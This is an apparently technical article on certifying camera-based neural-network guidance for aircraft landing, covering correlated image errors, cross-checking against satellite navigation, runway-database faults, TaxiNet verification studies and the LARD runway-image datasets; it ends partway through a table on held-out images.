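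A blended design therefore needs a protection level that covers errors in the filter's output, including those that entered the filter several seconds earlier. Bruvik and colleagues derive a protection level for single images and leave its integration into a full landing navigation system to future work.

### Twenty images are not twenty measurements

Averaging reduces noise if the errors differ from image to image. If 20 images each have an error of 1 metre, their average has an error of 1/√20, or 0.22 metres, when the errors are independent, but still 1 metre when they are identical.

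Consecutive runway images are close to the second case. They are taken a sixth of a second apart and show the same runway in the same light from almost the same angle. Whatever makes an edge hard to find in one image usually makes it hard to find in the next. Some errors do disappear from one image to the next, because a tiny change in the pixels can change a network's output, so the correlation has to be measured.

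Daedalean's engineers did this in their joint work with the FAA. They calculated the *integrated autocorrelation time*, which is roughly how long one must wait for a fresh, independent error:

*τ* = 1 + 2 Σ *ρ*(*t*)

Here *ρ*(*t*) is the correlation between errors *t* images apart. The result is a number of images, which the engineers converted to seconds. The table gives averages over the real approaches in the training set, along with values for two individual approaches.

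| Measurement | Average, training approaches | Valkaria, Florida (in training set) | Buochs, Switzerland (kept out of training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.1 s | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Inclination angle | 3.4 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Left-right angle | 3.0 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Bisector angle | 2.7 s | 1.6 s | 2.5 s |
| Distance to threshold | not given | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |

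At six images a second, 3 seconds is 18 images, so the roughly 120 images between 200 feet and touchdown contain about as much information as seven independent ones. If the correlation fades exponentially at this rate, the average of 20 images has an error of about 0.73 metres, which is closer to the 1 metre error of a single image than to the 0.22 metres expected if the errors were independent.

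These times still understate the problem, because the calculation subtracts each approach's average error before measuring correlation, which removes any error that lasts the whole approach. Daedalean's system had such errors at a runway missing from its training data, and averaging within an approach would not remove them.

A standard Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors are independent over time. With a gain of 0.1 and a camera noise of 1 metre, it computes a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. If the camera errors are correlated over 3 seconds, the true standard deviation is about 0.73 metres. The effect on rare errors is much larger. A bound set at 4.6 times the computed standard deviation, as in the single-image protection level, should fail about once in 200,000 times, but with these correlated errors it would fail about once in 21.

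To allow for the correlation in the camera's slowly changing error, engineers can make the filter estimate that error as one more unknown, give the filter fewer images, or enlarge *R*. All three remedies need a correlation time measured for the conditions of the landing, and the Buochs figures show how much this time can vary even within one approach.

### What Daedalean's filter comparison shows

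Daedalean's own filter used only images. It made its predictions from a simple model of a descending aircraft, without inertial data or the pilot's control inputs. The engineers compared it with two alternatives on two simulated approaches from 3 kilometres out. The first approach was a straight three-degree descent. The second swung about 200 metres to the side twice, on a slope that varied between 4.5 and 5.5 degrees. They ran each case 20 times with random errors in the network's six measurements.

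Without a filter, the six measurements had little bias, but the position calculated from them was noisy, especially on the curved approach. A two-second moving average reduced the noise without visible lag, though some large errors remained in height, distance and glide slope on the curved approach. The Kalman filter greatly reduced the noise and left no large outliers on either approach.

The comparison makes both filters look better than they should because the simulated errors were independent from one image to the next, which contradicts the correlation times the engineers had just measured. They acknowledge this assumption and say a full analysis could model the correlation. The effect would be large, since a plain two-second average cuts independent errors by 71% but cuts errors correlated over 3 seconds by only about 18%. The results are also plots of just two flight paths, so they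 don't provide a failure rate.

On the first approach flown in Florida, the guidance engaged 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. The filter's estimated uncertainty was also much smaller than the network's for single images. That estimate is hard to verify because the test needs a reference several times more accurate than the filter, and the engineers assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres for the GPS track.

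### The camera as an independent check

A check keeps the two sources separate until the final comparison. Suppose the camera guides the aircraft, a satellite receiver checks it, and each has a cross-track error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres, so a warning limit set at four standard deviations is 5.7 metres. In a single comparison, this check would miss a 10-metre camera error about once in a thousand times and a 6.5-metre error more than a quarter of the time.

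The budget for an autonomous airliner assumed a monitor that misses one dangerous error in a thousand. To achieve that at 6.5 metres, both sources would need a standard deviation of about 0.65 metres, which ordinary GPS cannot provide. Repeating the comparison helps only as far as the errors change between repeats. (Blending the two sources equally would halve the effect of an error in one of them, so there is a case for doing both.)

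Avoiding false alarms requires a higher limit. With about seven independent comparisons between 200 feet and touchdown, a limit at four standard deviations would cause a false alarm on about one landing in 2,300. If every alarm meant losing guidance, the FAA's criterion for autoland that must survive a failure would allow only about one false alarm in ten million landings. Meeting it would mean raising the limit to about 8 metres, and the check would then miss even more of the errors that matter.

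If only two sources are available and they disagree, the system cannot determine which is wrong. The aircraft can go around at 1,000 feet, but at 20 feet it needs a third source to identify the faulty one, such as the ILS, or inertial sensors if the error appeared suddenly.

Camera measurements can also be added to the receiver's own calculation to check the satellites. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem that an aircraft on approach may receive too few satellites for RAIM to work well. It treats photographed landmarks with known coordinates as extra satellites. One landmark adds two image coordinates and, if the aircraft's attitude is known, no new unknowns, so the receiver gains two surplus measurements. If the attitude is unknown, it adds three unknowns, so two landmarks are needed to gain one surplus measurement.

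The gain depends on matching each landmark to the right database entry. A wrong match supplies a false landmark position, much as a faulty satellite might broadcast a false orbit. In their 2022 review of visual navigation integrity, summarised by Bruvik and colleagues, Zhu, Meurer and Günther count such association errors among the main difficulties, along with dependence on the surroundings and the uncertainty of perception.

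When one source is used to check another, the evidence has to cover how often the check misses errors of the size that matters, its false-alarm rate over a whole landing, and how independent the two sources are.

### The camera as a fallback

A camera used only as a fallback can be harder to justify than one in constant use, even though the aircraft seldom relies on it. Suppose the camera guides one airliner landing in a hundred. Its share of the catastrophic-failure budget was 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing, so it could be dangerously wrong once in 20 million of the landings it guides. That is ten times stricter than the limit for a camera in constant use with a good monitor, because rare use loosens the limit by a factor of a hundred, but losing the source that served as monitor tightens it by a factor of a thousand.

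Even the factor of a hundred is an average. An airline that flies daily to an airport with frequent satellite interference may need the camera on most of its landings there, so a safety case should calculate the risk for those flights separately.

A dirty lens or shifted mounting on a fallback camera could go unnoticed for months if nothing uses the camera's output, so the system should compare that output with the main source on every approach while both are available. Engineers must also test the switch to the camera. If the two position estimates differ by 3 metres when the main source drops out, an autopilot that switches abruptly will start a sideways correction, perhaps seconds before touchdown.

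If the satellite signal is spoofed, something must first detect that the position is false, which again means resolving a disagreement between two sources. Bruvik and colleagues envision the reverse arrangement, where other instruments take over when the camera's protection level exceeds the alert limit. The camera's own calculation triggers the change, and the pilot or autopilot returns to an instrument with an established safety record.

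### Causes that several instruments share

All these calculations assume that the sources fail independently. Suppose the camera and the satellite guidance are each dangerously wrong once in 10,000 landings. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong in the same landing once in 100 million. But if some shared cause misleads both once in a million landings, the total is about one in a million, roughly 100 times the calculated rate. Engineers can multiply the remaining failure rates only after they have found the shared causes and either removed them or counted them separately.

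The runway database is the most important one, and its errors can have different effects. If an entry places the whole runway 10 metres too far left, satellite guidance will lead the aircraft 10 metres to the left. The camera detects the real runway, so comparing the two can reveal the error. Blending them without this check would guide the aircraft to a position between the real runway and the one in the database.

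Other wrong database entries leave the camera and satellite guidance in agreement. If an airport moves a threshold 300 metres along the runway during construction and the database keeps the old position, satellite guidance leads to the old threshold. A network that locates the ends of the pavement does too, because the corners it finds match the old entry. Similarly, if the database gives an approach angle of 2.5 degrees where obstacles require 3, both sources will show the aircraft exactly on its path when it is 44 metres too low at 5 kilometres. Selecting the wrong parallel runway can also lead both sources to guide the aircraft to that runway.

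A wrong runway width affects only the camera's estimates, so other instruments can reveal the error if the check compares the right quantity. The error multiplies every distance by the same factor but doesn't change the angles. On Daedalean's second test flight, a slightly wrong width made the estimated distance and height too small, but the glide slope angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track, so comparing angles would have missed the error. Comparing speeds would be a better test. If the listed width is 10% too small, the camera's estimates give an approach speed of 65 metres a second for an aircraft flying at 72, and the inertial sensors can show that this is wrong.

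A database error also affects every landing on its runway, rather than occurring at random. If one entry in 10,000 is dangerous and all runways have equal traffic, one landing in 10,000 uses a dangerous entry. That is 200,000 times the allowance of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the database shares with the computers and autopilot. No plausible error rate would be low enough, so the evidence has to come from surveys, controlled data processing and a check of each entry.

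Some other shared causes are less obvious:

| Shared item | How one fault can affect several sources | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | An image dated 0.1 seconds wrong shifts the position 7 metres along the track. If the nose is turning at 3 degrees a second and inertial sensors supply the attitude, it also shifts it 5 metres sideways at 1 kilometre. | Measured delays under full computer load |
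| Inertial attitude | Satellite data often correct the inertial sensors, so spoofing can disturb the attitude that the camera uses. | Spoofing tests of the whole system |
| Camera mounting | Two cameras on one bracket turn together when it bends. | Alignment checks in flight, at different temperatures and loads |
| Power and computers | One failure removes the guidance and its monitor together. | Separate supplies and processors, tested by switching each off |

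Using inertial attitude in the camera's position calculation cuts the position bounds about tenfold, but it also makes the camera system less independent of the inertial instruments. Designers could run one calculation with the inertial attitude for accuracy and another without it as a check, although the second would have much wider bounds.

A landing system whose filter uses only images may still depend on satellite positioning for other functions. In Daedalean's test flights, GPS helped to select the runway at the start. The design also used a rough position, for example from satellite and inertial data, to decide whether the aircraft was inside the operating limits. A spoofed position could therefore switch off correct guidance or point the system towards the wrong runway.

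### Testing the combination

Recorded flights are a good way to find some of these faults. For its landing images, Airbus took the runway corners from aeronautical databases and the aircraft's reference position from differential GPS, which uses a ground station to correct satellite errors. With a reference position this accurate, a misplaced database corner should appear as a constant mismatch at one runway, unless the network has learned the same mistake from training images of that runway. Engineers can also replay a recording with an added fault, such as a 0.1-second delay or an altered runway width, and check whether the monitor reacts.

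A recording contains only the weather and light of the day it was made. Zhu and colleagues built their simulator because test crews cannot freely introduce bad visual conditions, sensor disturbances or inconsistent prior information, or repeat them systematically. The simulator generates stereo images and inertial measurements on one clock, and an explicit chain of coordinate conversions links the globe, runway, aircraft, inertial sensors, camera and image. Testers can insert a deliberate error at each conversion. They must also add timing errors, because a simulator with perfect time stamps will never produce the timing faults of a real aircraft.

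## Flare, touchdown and rollout

Most measurements so far come from the approach. Daedalean designed its landing system to stop guiding 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) before the threshold. An aircraft on a three-degree path that crosses the threshold at 50 feet is about 145 feet above runway level at that point. An airliner at 140 knots would be nearly eight seconds from the threshold and would still have to flare, touch down and roll out. FAA and Daedalean exclude short final and touchdown from the system's intended use. For an autonomous aircraft, they leave the end of the landing to an extension of the system or to another system.

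The prototype continued to give guidance down to touchdown in Florida, but the joint report does not evaluate that part. Future Transport News's description of the system as working "till touch-down" is true of the prototype but is not evidence of its accuracy there.

### What the camera loses near the ground

The example camera used earlier produces an image about 4,000 pixels wide and covers about 15 degrees to each side. The near corners of a 50-metre-wide runway leave the image when the aircraft is about 90 metres from the threshold, just over a second before it gets there. A wider lens would keep the corners in view longer, but each pixel would cover a larger angle, making every other measurement coarser.

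After that, only the two far corners remain, which are too few to determine a full pose. They still give a position when combined with attitude from the inertial sensors, but the protection-level method of Bruvik and colleagues then cannot account for even one misplaced corner.

Runway lines suit this phase better than corners do. They stay in view longer, and the height that Daedalean's system calculates from the angle between the side lines becomes more precise near the ground. When the camera is 15 metres up, a one-degree error in that angle changes the calculated height by 0.3 metres, compared with 1.8 metres in the earlier example. The distance calculation still needs the threshold, so another source has to supply the position along the runway once the threshold is out of view. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), an Airbus-supported study, covers the detection of runway lines.

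After touchdown, the aircraft's camera may be only 5 metres above the runway. At that height, a painted centreline stripe 37 metres long is about 13 pixels tall in the image when it is 300 metres away, and just over one pixel tall at 1 kilometre. The nearest markings are the clearest, but raising the nose hides some of them. The nearest visible point on the runway is about 25 metres ahead for a level camera and about 50 metres ahead for one tilted up by 6 degrees.

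The markings may also be hard to see. Tyres leave dark rubber where aircraft touch down, wheels and reverse thrust throw up spray, and snow can cover the markings. FAA and Daedalean require the centreline and designation markings to be clearly visible, which excludes, for example, snow-covered runways. Visibility is harder to guarantee during the rollout, because the aircraft can create its own spray after the decision to land.

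### Why a metre of height matters

A common rule for the flare makes the descent rate proportional to height plus a small constant. For example:

descent rate (feet per second) = (height in feet + 10) / 5

This gives a descent rate of 12 feet a second at 50 feet, which matches the normal approach, and 2 feet a second at touchdown. If the height measurement is 1 metre too high throughout the flare, the wheels touch at 2.7 feet a second, which is firmer but harmless. If it is 1 metre too low, the aircraft touches down about 1.7 seconds late and uses about 120 metres more runway. If it is more than 3 metres too low, the aircraft levels off above the runway and never lands, though an error of that size would be unimportant at 200 feet.

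With a camera, such an error can arise in two ways. First, the camera measures its own height, but the flare depends on the height of the wheels. If the camera is 25 metres ahead of the main wheels, raising the nose by 3 degrees lifts it by 1.3 metres relative to them, so the computer must correct for pitch without delay. Second, the runway width in the database may be wrong. A width listed 10% too large adds 1.5 metres to the calculated height when the camera is 15 metres above the runway, and 0.5 metres at touchdown, when the camera is still 5 metres above it.

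An airliner's radio altimeter measures height without light or markings, so a camera could be used to check it. In a light aircraft without a radio altimeter, the camera would have to meet the height requirement itself or rely on satellite positioning.

### Steering after touchdown

Conventional autopilots change control modes for this part of the landing. In an older report for the US Air Force, Woloshen lists runway alignment and rollout guidance as separate modes after localizer tracking. The rollout mode needs the aircraft's cross-track position and its heading relative to the centreline. At high speed the rudder does most of the steering. The rudder's force is proportional to the square of the speed, so the nosewheel gradually takes over as the aircraft slows.

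The lines on the runway provide both measurements, as they do on the approach. With the camera 5 metres up, a 1-metre offset tilts the near part of the centreline by about 11 degrees in the image, so the offset is easy to measure when the line is clean and well lit.

The difficulty is how little time there is to correct a mistake. At 67 metres a second (130 knots), an aircraft whose path points 2 degrees away from the centreline moves sideways by:

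67 × sin 2° ≈ 2.3 metres per second

A small business jet with its outer wheels 1.5 metres from its own centreline has 21 metres to spare on each side of a 45-metre runway. It would reach the edge in about 9 seconds, and an airliner with 16 metres to spare would reach it in about 7. Braking adds little time because the aircraft still follows the same line across the runway. Decelerating at 2 metres per second squared gives the business jet less than two more seconds. A monitor or pilot has to detect the error early enough to leave time for steering back.

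Interruptions in runway detection matter for the same reason. On two Florida approaches with deliberate sharp turns, Daedalean's prototype lost track of the runway for a few seconds because its computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. A three-second gap during this rollout would allow 7 metres of drift if nothing else were steering the aircraft. Inertial sensors could cover a gap of that length if the heading was correct when the gap began.

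### TaxiNet in simulation

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing prototype never intended for service, is the most closely studied learned system for following a runway centreline. A camera on the right wing photographs the surface ahead, and a neural network estimates the cross-track error in metres and the heading error in degrees. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested the taxiing system in the X-Plane flight simulator. The tests varied the weather, the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, and the aircraft's starting position, which was up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off heading. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Each version in the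 table went through about 4,000 runs.

| TaxiNet version | Passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

To find the causes, the researchers gave the controller the true position and heading. It then passed every test it had previously failed, so the failures came from the network. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and where another runway crossed and interrupted the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. Switching off shadows in the simulator removed the afternoon problem. A simulated tyre mark had a negligible effect, which is mildly reassuring, although a touchdown zone coated in rubber is a harder test.

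The version retrained with extra images of the crossing did better there but worse along most of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an already retrained network further with more images of the crossing, and its pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. Even the best version left the runway in one run out of 200. The starting positions were deliberately difficult, so this is not an estimate of the rate in service, but it is far above the one in a million that the FAA allows for an automatic rollout.

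### A proof over generated images

Simulation can find failures but cannot rule them out. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried to prove that a small version of TaxiNet would keep a Cessna 208B on a runway with edges 10 metres from the centreline. The aircraft taxied at 5 metres a second, and its network received images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The controller set the steering angle *φ* in degrees from the estimated cross-track position *p* in metres and heading error *θ* in degrees:

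*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

A proof is hard because nobody can write down which combinations of 128 pixel values look like a runway. The researchers therefore trained a second network to generate runway images from a position, a heading and two numbers that account for other variation. Joining this network to TaxiNet gave them a single calculation from position and heading to steering. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and a verification program calculated limits on the possible steering angles for each cell. They used these limits to work out every cell the aircraft could reach next.

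The proof covers an aircraft that starts anywhere between the runway edges with a reasonably small heading error. It is inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near an edge and points outwards, which may not have room to turn. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The guarantee holds only for images that the second network can generate. That network was trained on images from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to later work. A proof like this can reveal a failure such as the one at the runway crossing only if the network can generate images of the crossing. The proof also omits random pixel noise. *SAVER* (2024) added such noise to the images and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline with a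 10-degree heading error. After 100 metres of taxiing, the likelihood that the controller had brought the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%.

The steering rule affects how much harm a wrong estimate does. With the rule above, a constant 2-degree error in the estimated heading leaves the aircraft about 1.2 metres off the centreline if the position estimate is right. If the rule gave heading ten times as much weight, the offset would be about 12 metres, beyond the runway edge. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) found this kind of failure in a controller with a large heading weight, which drifted off course while its estimates showed it aligned. Another controller gave too much weight to cross-track position, over-corrected and left the runway. For the controller the paper verified, the proof held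 with assumed error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the network's errors. The proof does not cover what happens in the other 0.32%, about one image in 300.

### From network errors to failure probabilities

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculated the probability of failure for a larger TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Failure was defined as the aircraft going more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. On 11,108 test images, the network's average error was 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading.

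The method replaces the camera and network with a table of the network's error rates. It sorts positions into five classes and headings into three, then counts how often the network confuses one class with another. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, for instance, the network was right 67.5% of the time and placed the aircraft in the left-turned class 30.4% of the time. These frequencies go into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program then calculates the chance of reaching a failure.

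The researchers also tested a run-time check that examines values inside the network and rejects images likely to produce a large error. It accepted 82.1% of the images. The researchers plot their results as curves. The table gives approximate values derived from their published probabilities, for an aircraft that starts straight and on the centreline.

| Steering decisions | Check used | More than 8 m off | Turned more than 35° |
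|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 7% | 9% |
| 9 | Yes | 4% | 4% |
| 29 | No | 21% | 25% |
| 29 | Yes | 14% | 13% |

Rejecting doubtful images appears to reduce failures by roughly a third to a half. This comparison is more useful than the absolute values, which are not accident rates because the model is so coarse that a single wrong turn moves the aircraft a whole class in both position and heading.

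That benefit depends on rejections being independent, which may not be true on a real runway. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, up to ten times. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but a shadow that causes the first rejection will probably cause the next nine as well. The model also treats the network's errors as independent from one step to the next and assumes that conditions in use match those in the test images.

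A change in lighting alone can violate that last assumption. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Because an average would misrepresent both conditions, they build a separate error table for each and calculate a bound on the failure probability that holds whatever order the conditions occur in. This is a better basis for a safety case, but someone still has to list the conditions and collect representative images for each.

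### Taxi speed is not landing speed

None of these TaxiNet results shows that a camera can steer an aircraft just after touchdown. A 2-degree heading error takes two minutes to carry an aircraft 21 metres sideways at 5 metres a second, but only 9 seconds at 67 metres a second.

The controller would not transfer to rollout either. For an aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and correctly aligned, the rule that Katz and colleagues verified commands 3.7 degrees of steering. In their model, which places the wheels 5 metres apart from front to back, this produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared at taxi speed. At 67 metres a second, the same steering angle would require about 58 metres per second squared, nearly six times the acceleration of gravity, and the tyres would skid long before reaching that. A rollout controller has to steer far more gently and use the rudder,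 and its safe starting region has to come from a model that includes tyre grip, crosswind and braking, all of which the taxi model omits.

Researchers are still working on the taxi problem. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) again uses a small TaxiNet with the same steering weights.

### Evidence from actual touchdowns

Vision guidance has also been used for landings outside Airbus's ATTOL project. AINonline (2019) reported an automatic landing of a Diamond DA42 light aircraft with vision-assisted navigation. But a count of successful landings does not show how close the height or heading came to a dangerous error.

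*FalconWing* (2025) measures touchdown error for an ultra-light model aircraft flying indoors. The researchers made ten real landings, with powder on the landing gear to mark the runway, then replayed the ten starts in a simulator. The vision-based controller landed every time, with an average sideways error of 0.37 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for a controller that received the aircraft's true state. Ten successes in ten attempts could still occur with a failure rate of about one in four, and the slow indoor model has no high-speed rollout.

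For a full-sized aircraft, the first missing evidence is continuous recordings from a height of 150 feet until the aircraft slows to taxi speed, with independent measurements of wheel height, cross-track position and heading. Engineers could collect much of this during ordinary landings, with the camera recording but not steering. The recordings would need to include wet, rubber-coated and partly snow-covered runways, crosswinds and night lighting. Engineers would need to report errors separately for the flare and for each range of rollout speed. The recordings would also show how long the camera loses sight of the markings at a time, which determines how much drift the inertial sensors have to prevent. Because these recordings cannot show how the aircraft responds when the camera steers, engineers would also need simulations with realistic tyre and rudder behaviour, followed by flight tests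 in which a pilot can take over.

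## Training images, operating limits and unfamiliar scenes

A network's measured accuracy applies only to conditions like those in its test images. A company therefore has to specify in advance which runways, weather, light and flight positions its system is for. These *operating limits* (many papers call them the operational design domain) determine which images the engineers must collect and when the system may give guidance.

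### Limits written as numbers

"Clear weather on a normal approach" is too vague to test. For Daedalean's landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues use measurable ranges wherever they can:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Descent angle | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | under 5 degrees |
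| Nose direction relative to the runway | under 30 degrees |
| Pitch and roll | under 20 and 30 degrees |
| Sun | more than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | at least 4 km |
| Runway | hard surface, fairly maintained, with clearly visible centreline and designation markings |

The ranges also restrict one another. At 2 nautical miles on an 8-degree slope, an aircraft is about 1,730 feet above the runway, so over level ground no permitted position comes near 2,300 feet. On a 2.5-degree slope, the aircraft drops below 100 feet about 0.35 nautical miles out, before it reaches the distance limit. Engineers who tried to collect images across the whole of every range would need some that the other limits exclude.

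The network receives only pixels, so limits on sun and weather must also be expressed as limits on the image. The study's sample requirements are a completely visible runway, brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5. Software can check these numbers on every image, but it cannot check a description like "fairly maintained". *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) addresses the same problem for the LARD images.

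A limit on the sun's height may not match a limit on the light that reaches the sensor, because the sun's height only roughly indicates that light. Daedalean's camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures darkened at dusk more than the scene did to the eye. During seven approaches in fading light in Florida, the distance at which guidance started fell from about 1.4 nautical miles but stayed above 1. Engineers need measurements like these to choose the limit.

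### Why full ranges can hide an empty dataset

If engineers divide the ranges of distance, descent angle and sideways angle into ten intervals each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations. Ten well-chosen images can cover every interval in all three ranges, but they cover only ten of those combinations, or 1%.

Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position measurements into ten intervals and calculated a *coverage ratio*, the share of the 1,000 possible combinations that contained at least one image. Their images filled about 700. The empty combinations were mostly positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent far to one side. Their plots also show too few images taken close to the runway with the aircraft's nose pointing well away from it.

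A ratio of 70% is weaker evidence than it seems. One image is enough to fill a combination, and the engineers pooled their training and validation images, so a filled combination may contain no images for testing the network. The ratio also covers only position. A coarse description of the surroundings could divide the sun's height, the sun's direction, the runway's width and its length into three intervals each, and add four seasons, three kinds of weather, three types of runway and lights on or off, which makes 5,832 combinations. These conditions hardly change during an approach, so the number of approaches matters more than the number of images. Daedalean's 200,000 real images, at six a second and about 90 seconds per approach, come from about 370 approaches, enough to fill at most 6% of the combinations.

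No company can collect images of every combination of conditions, so engineers have to argue which combinations matter. In the study, the engineers found no images with the sun more than 70 degrees high, but they reasoned that images would differ little between 70 and 90 degrees. That argument is sound for glare, but it would not justify the other gaps they found, which included bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres. Each condition should also make up the same share of the images as it does of flights in service, or the average error on the images will not represent the average error in service.

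### LARD and LARD V2

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset of runway images because companies had kept theirs private. Most of the images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 frames from real landing videos.

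Each label gives the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. For synthetic images, software calculates them from the corners' ground coordinates and the camera's position. People marked them by hand in the real frames. The videos do not include the aircraft's position or the camera's details, so they can be used to test whether a network finds the corners but not whether the resulting pose is right.

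*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger successor, with images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator.

| | LARD | LARD V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | about 16,700 | about 110,000 |
| Airports | 16 for training, 40 for testing | 260, about half for each |
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the threshold |
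| Descent angle | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees | 1.8 to 5.2 degrees |
| Nose direction | within 10 degrees | within 18.5 to 24 degrees, depending on distance |
| Conditions | clear daylight | clear daylight |

The LARD V2 team planned to generate 147,000 images, using 30 random positions for each of about 980 runways in each image source. *LARD 2.0*, a set of conference slides (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), reports that 115,259 remained after cleaning. The team discarded images with impossible terrain or with badly degraded or missing runway markings. This removes faults in the satellite pictures, but it can also remove images of worn runways that a real aircraft would have to land on.

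Even the sign of an angle can be wrong in a written limit. The paper allows a pitch from 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up, but the slides reverse the signs. The paper's example camera points slightly downwards, which fits the paper's range. But airliners usually approach with the nose slightly up, so that range can describe only a camera that tilts down.

Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector on each of five image sources and tested each detector on all five. The X-Plane detector worked well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources. Detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both drape flat satellite pictures over terrain, worked fairly well on each other's images. Google Earth was the best single training source, and a detector trained on all five had the best average score. Images from two simulators can therefore look realistic to a person and still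 differ enough that a detector trained on one works poorly on the other.

Neither LARD paper measures the further drop in performance from synthetic to real images. The slides include a test on video of a real landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but give no score. Daedalean trained its network on both kinds of image and tested it on randomly held-out ones. For one measurement, the distance in the picture from the vanishing point to the threshold, the network's typical error was 0.8 pixels on synthetic images and 1.6 on real ones. Tests on synthetic images therefore overstate a network's accuracy on real ones, although part of the error on real images may come from the labels.

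### How accurate the labels are

A trained annotator needed about 20 seconds to mark a runway in one of Daedalean's images, or about 1,100 hours for the whole collection. One team marked the images, and the development team then inspected a small random sample and accepted or rejected the whole batch. The inspectors could not correct labels. Separating labelling from inspection is sensible, but a small sample can miss bad labels. If 2% of the labels are bad, a sample of 50 will contain no bad ones about 36% of the time.

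Consistent labelling errors are harder to find than careless ones. If annotators always mark the runway's edge slightly too far out, the network learns to do the same. Its measured error stays small because the same annotators labelled the test images. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend checking labels against independent data, such as the aircraft's satellite-navigation track.

Synthetic images avoid hand-marking errors, but their labels depend on a list of runway coordinates. The coordinates in the open database behind LARD V2 are typically wrong by a few metres. A sideways error of 3 metres moves a runway corner by 2.7 pixels in a LARD V2 image taken from 1 kilometre away, and would move it by 22 pixels with the sharper example camera used earlier.

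To correct the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues rendered a view from directly above each threshold and trained a detector to draw a box around its white stripes. They took the lower corners of the box as the runway's corners. Rotating the runway by one degree in the image moves a corner of a 45-metre-wide box by about 0.8 metres. ICAO's marking standard also allows the stripes to stop 3 metres short of each runway edge. If a network learned to measure the 39 metres of stripes on a 45-metre runway, but the navigation database listed the full width, the aircraft would seem 15% farther away than it is.

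These errors limit any claim of sub-pixel accuracy. For the example camera, half a pixel at 1 kilometre is 7 centimetres on the ground, so someone must know the true position of each corner at least that well. ICAO requires an accuracy of only 1 metre for published threshold coordinates. If label and network errors are unrelated, their squares add:

(measured error)² = (network error)² + (label error)²

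If the measured error is 2.1 pixels and the label error is 2.0, the network's error is about 0.6 pixels. But the network's error would be about 0.9 pixels if the label error were really 1.9, and zero if it were 2.1. With errors this close, a claim about the network's accuracy depends almost entirely on how well engineers know the label error.

The half-pixel errors that Valentin and colleagues measured on LARD should be interpreted with extra caution. They split the data randomly, so a network could learn each runway's label error in training and reproduce it in the test, and the measured error would not include it.

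### Why whole airports must stay apart

Daedalean used about 85% of its images for training. If engineers pick the rest at random from continuous recordings, about 98% of the held-out images will have a training image taken a sixth of a second before or after, so a network can do well on them by memorizing the runway.

Each airport has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set, as in LARD V2. Splitting by runway is not enough, because the two directions of one runway share pavement, and parallel runways share terrain, buildings and lighting. With whole airports kept together, the sample size for a claim about new airports is about 130 airports, not the tens of thousands of images taken there.

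Balduzzi and colleagues measured the difference on several sets of held-out images. The table gives the errors of a network partway through training. A well-calibrated network would have 68% of its errors within the standard deviation it reports.

| Held-out images | Typical left-right angle error | Typical threshold distance error | Threshold distance error exceeded by 5% of images | Angle errors within one stated standard deviation |
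|---|---|---|---|---|
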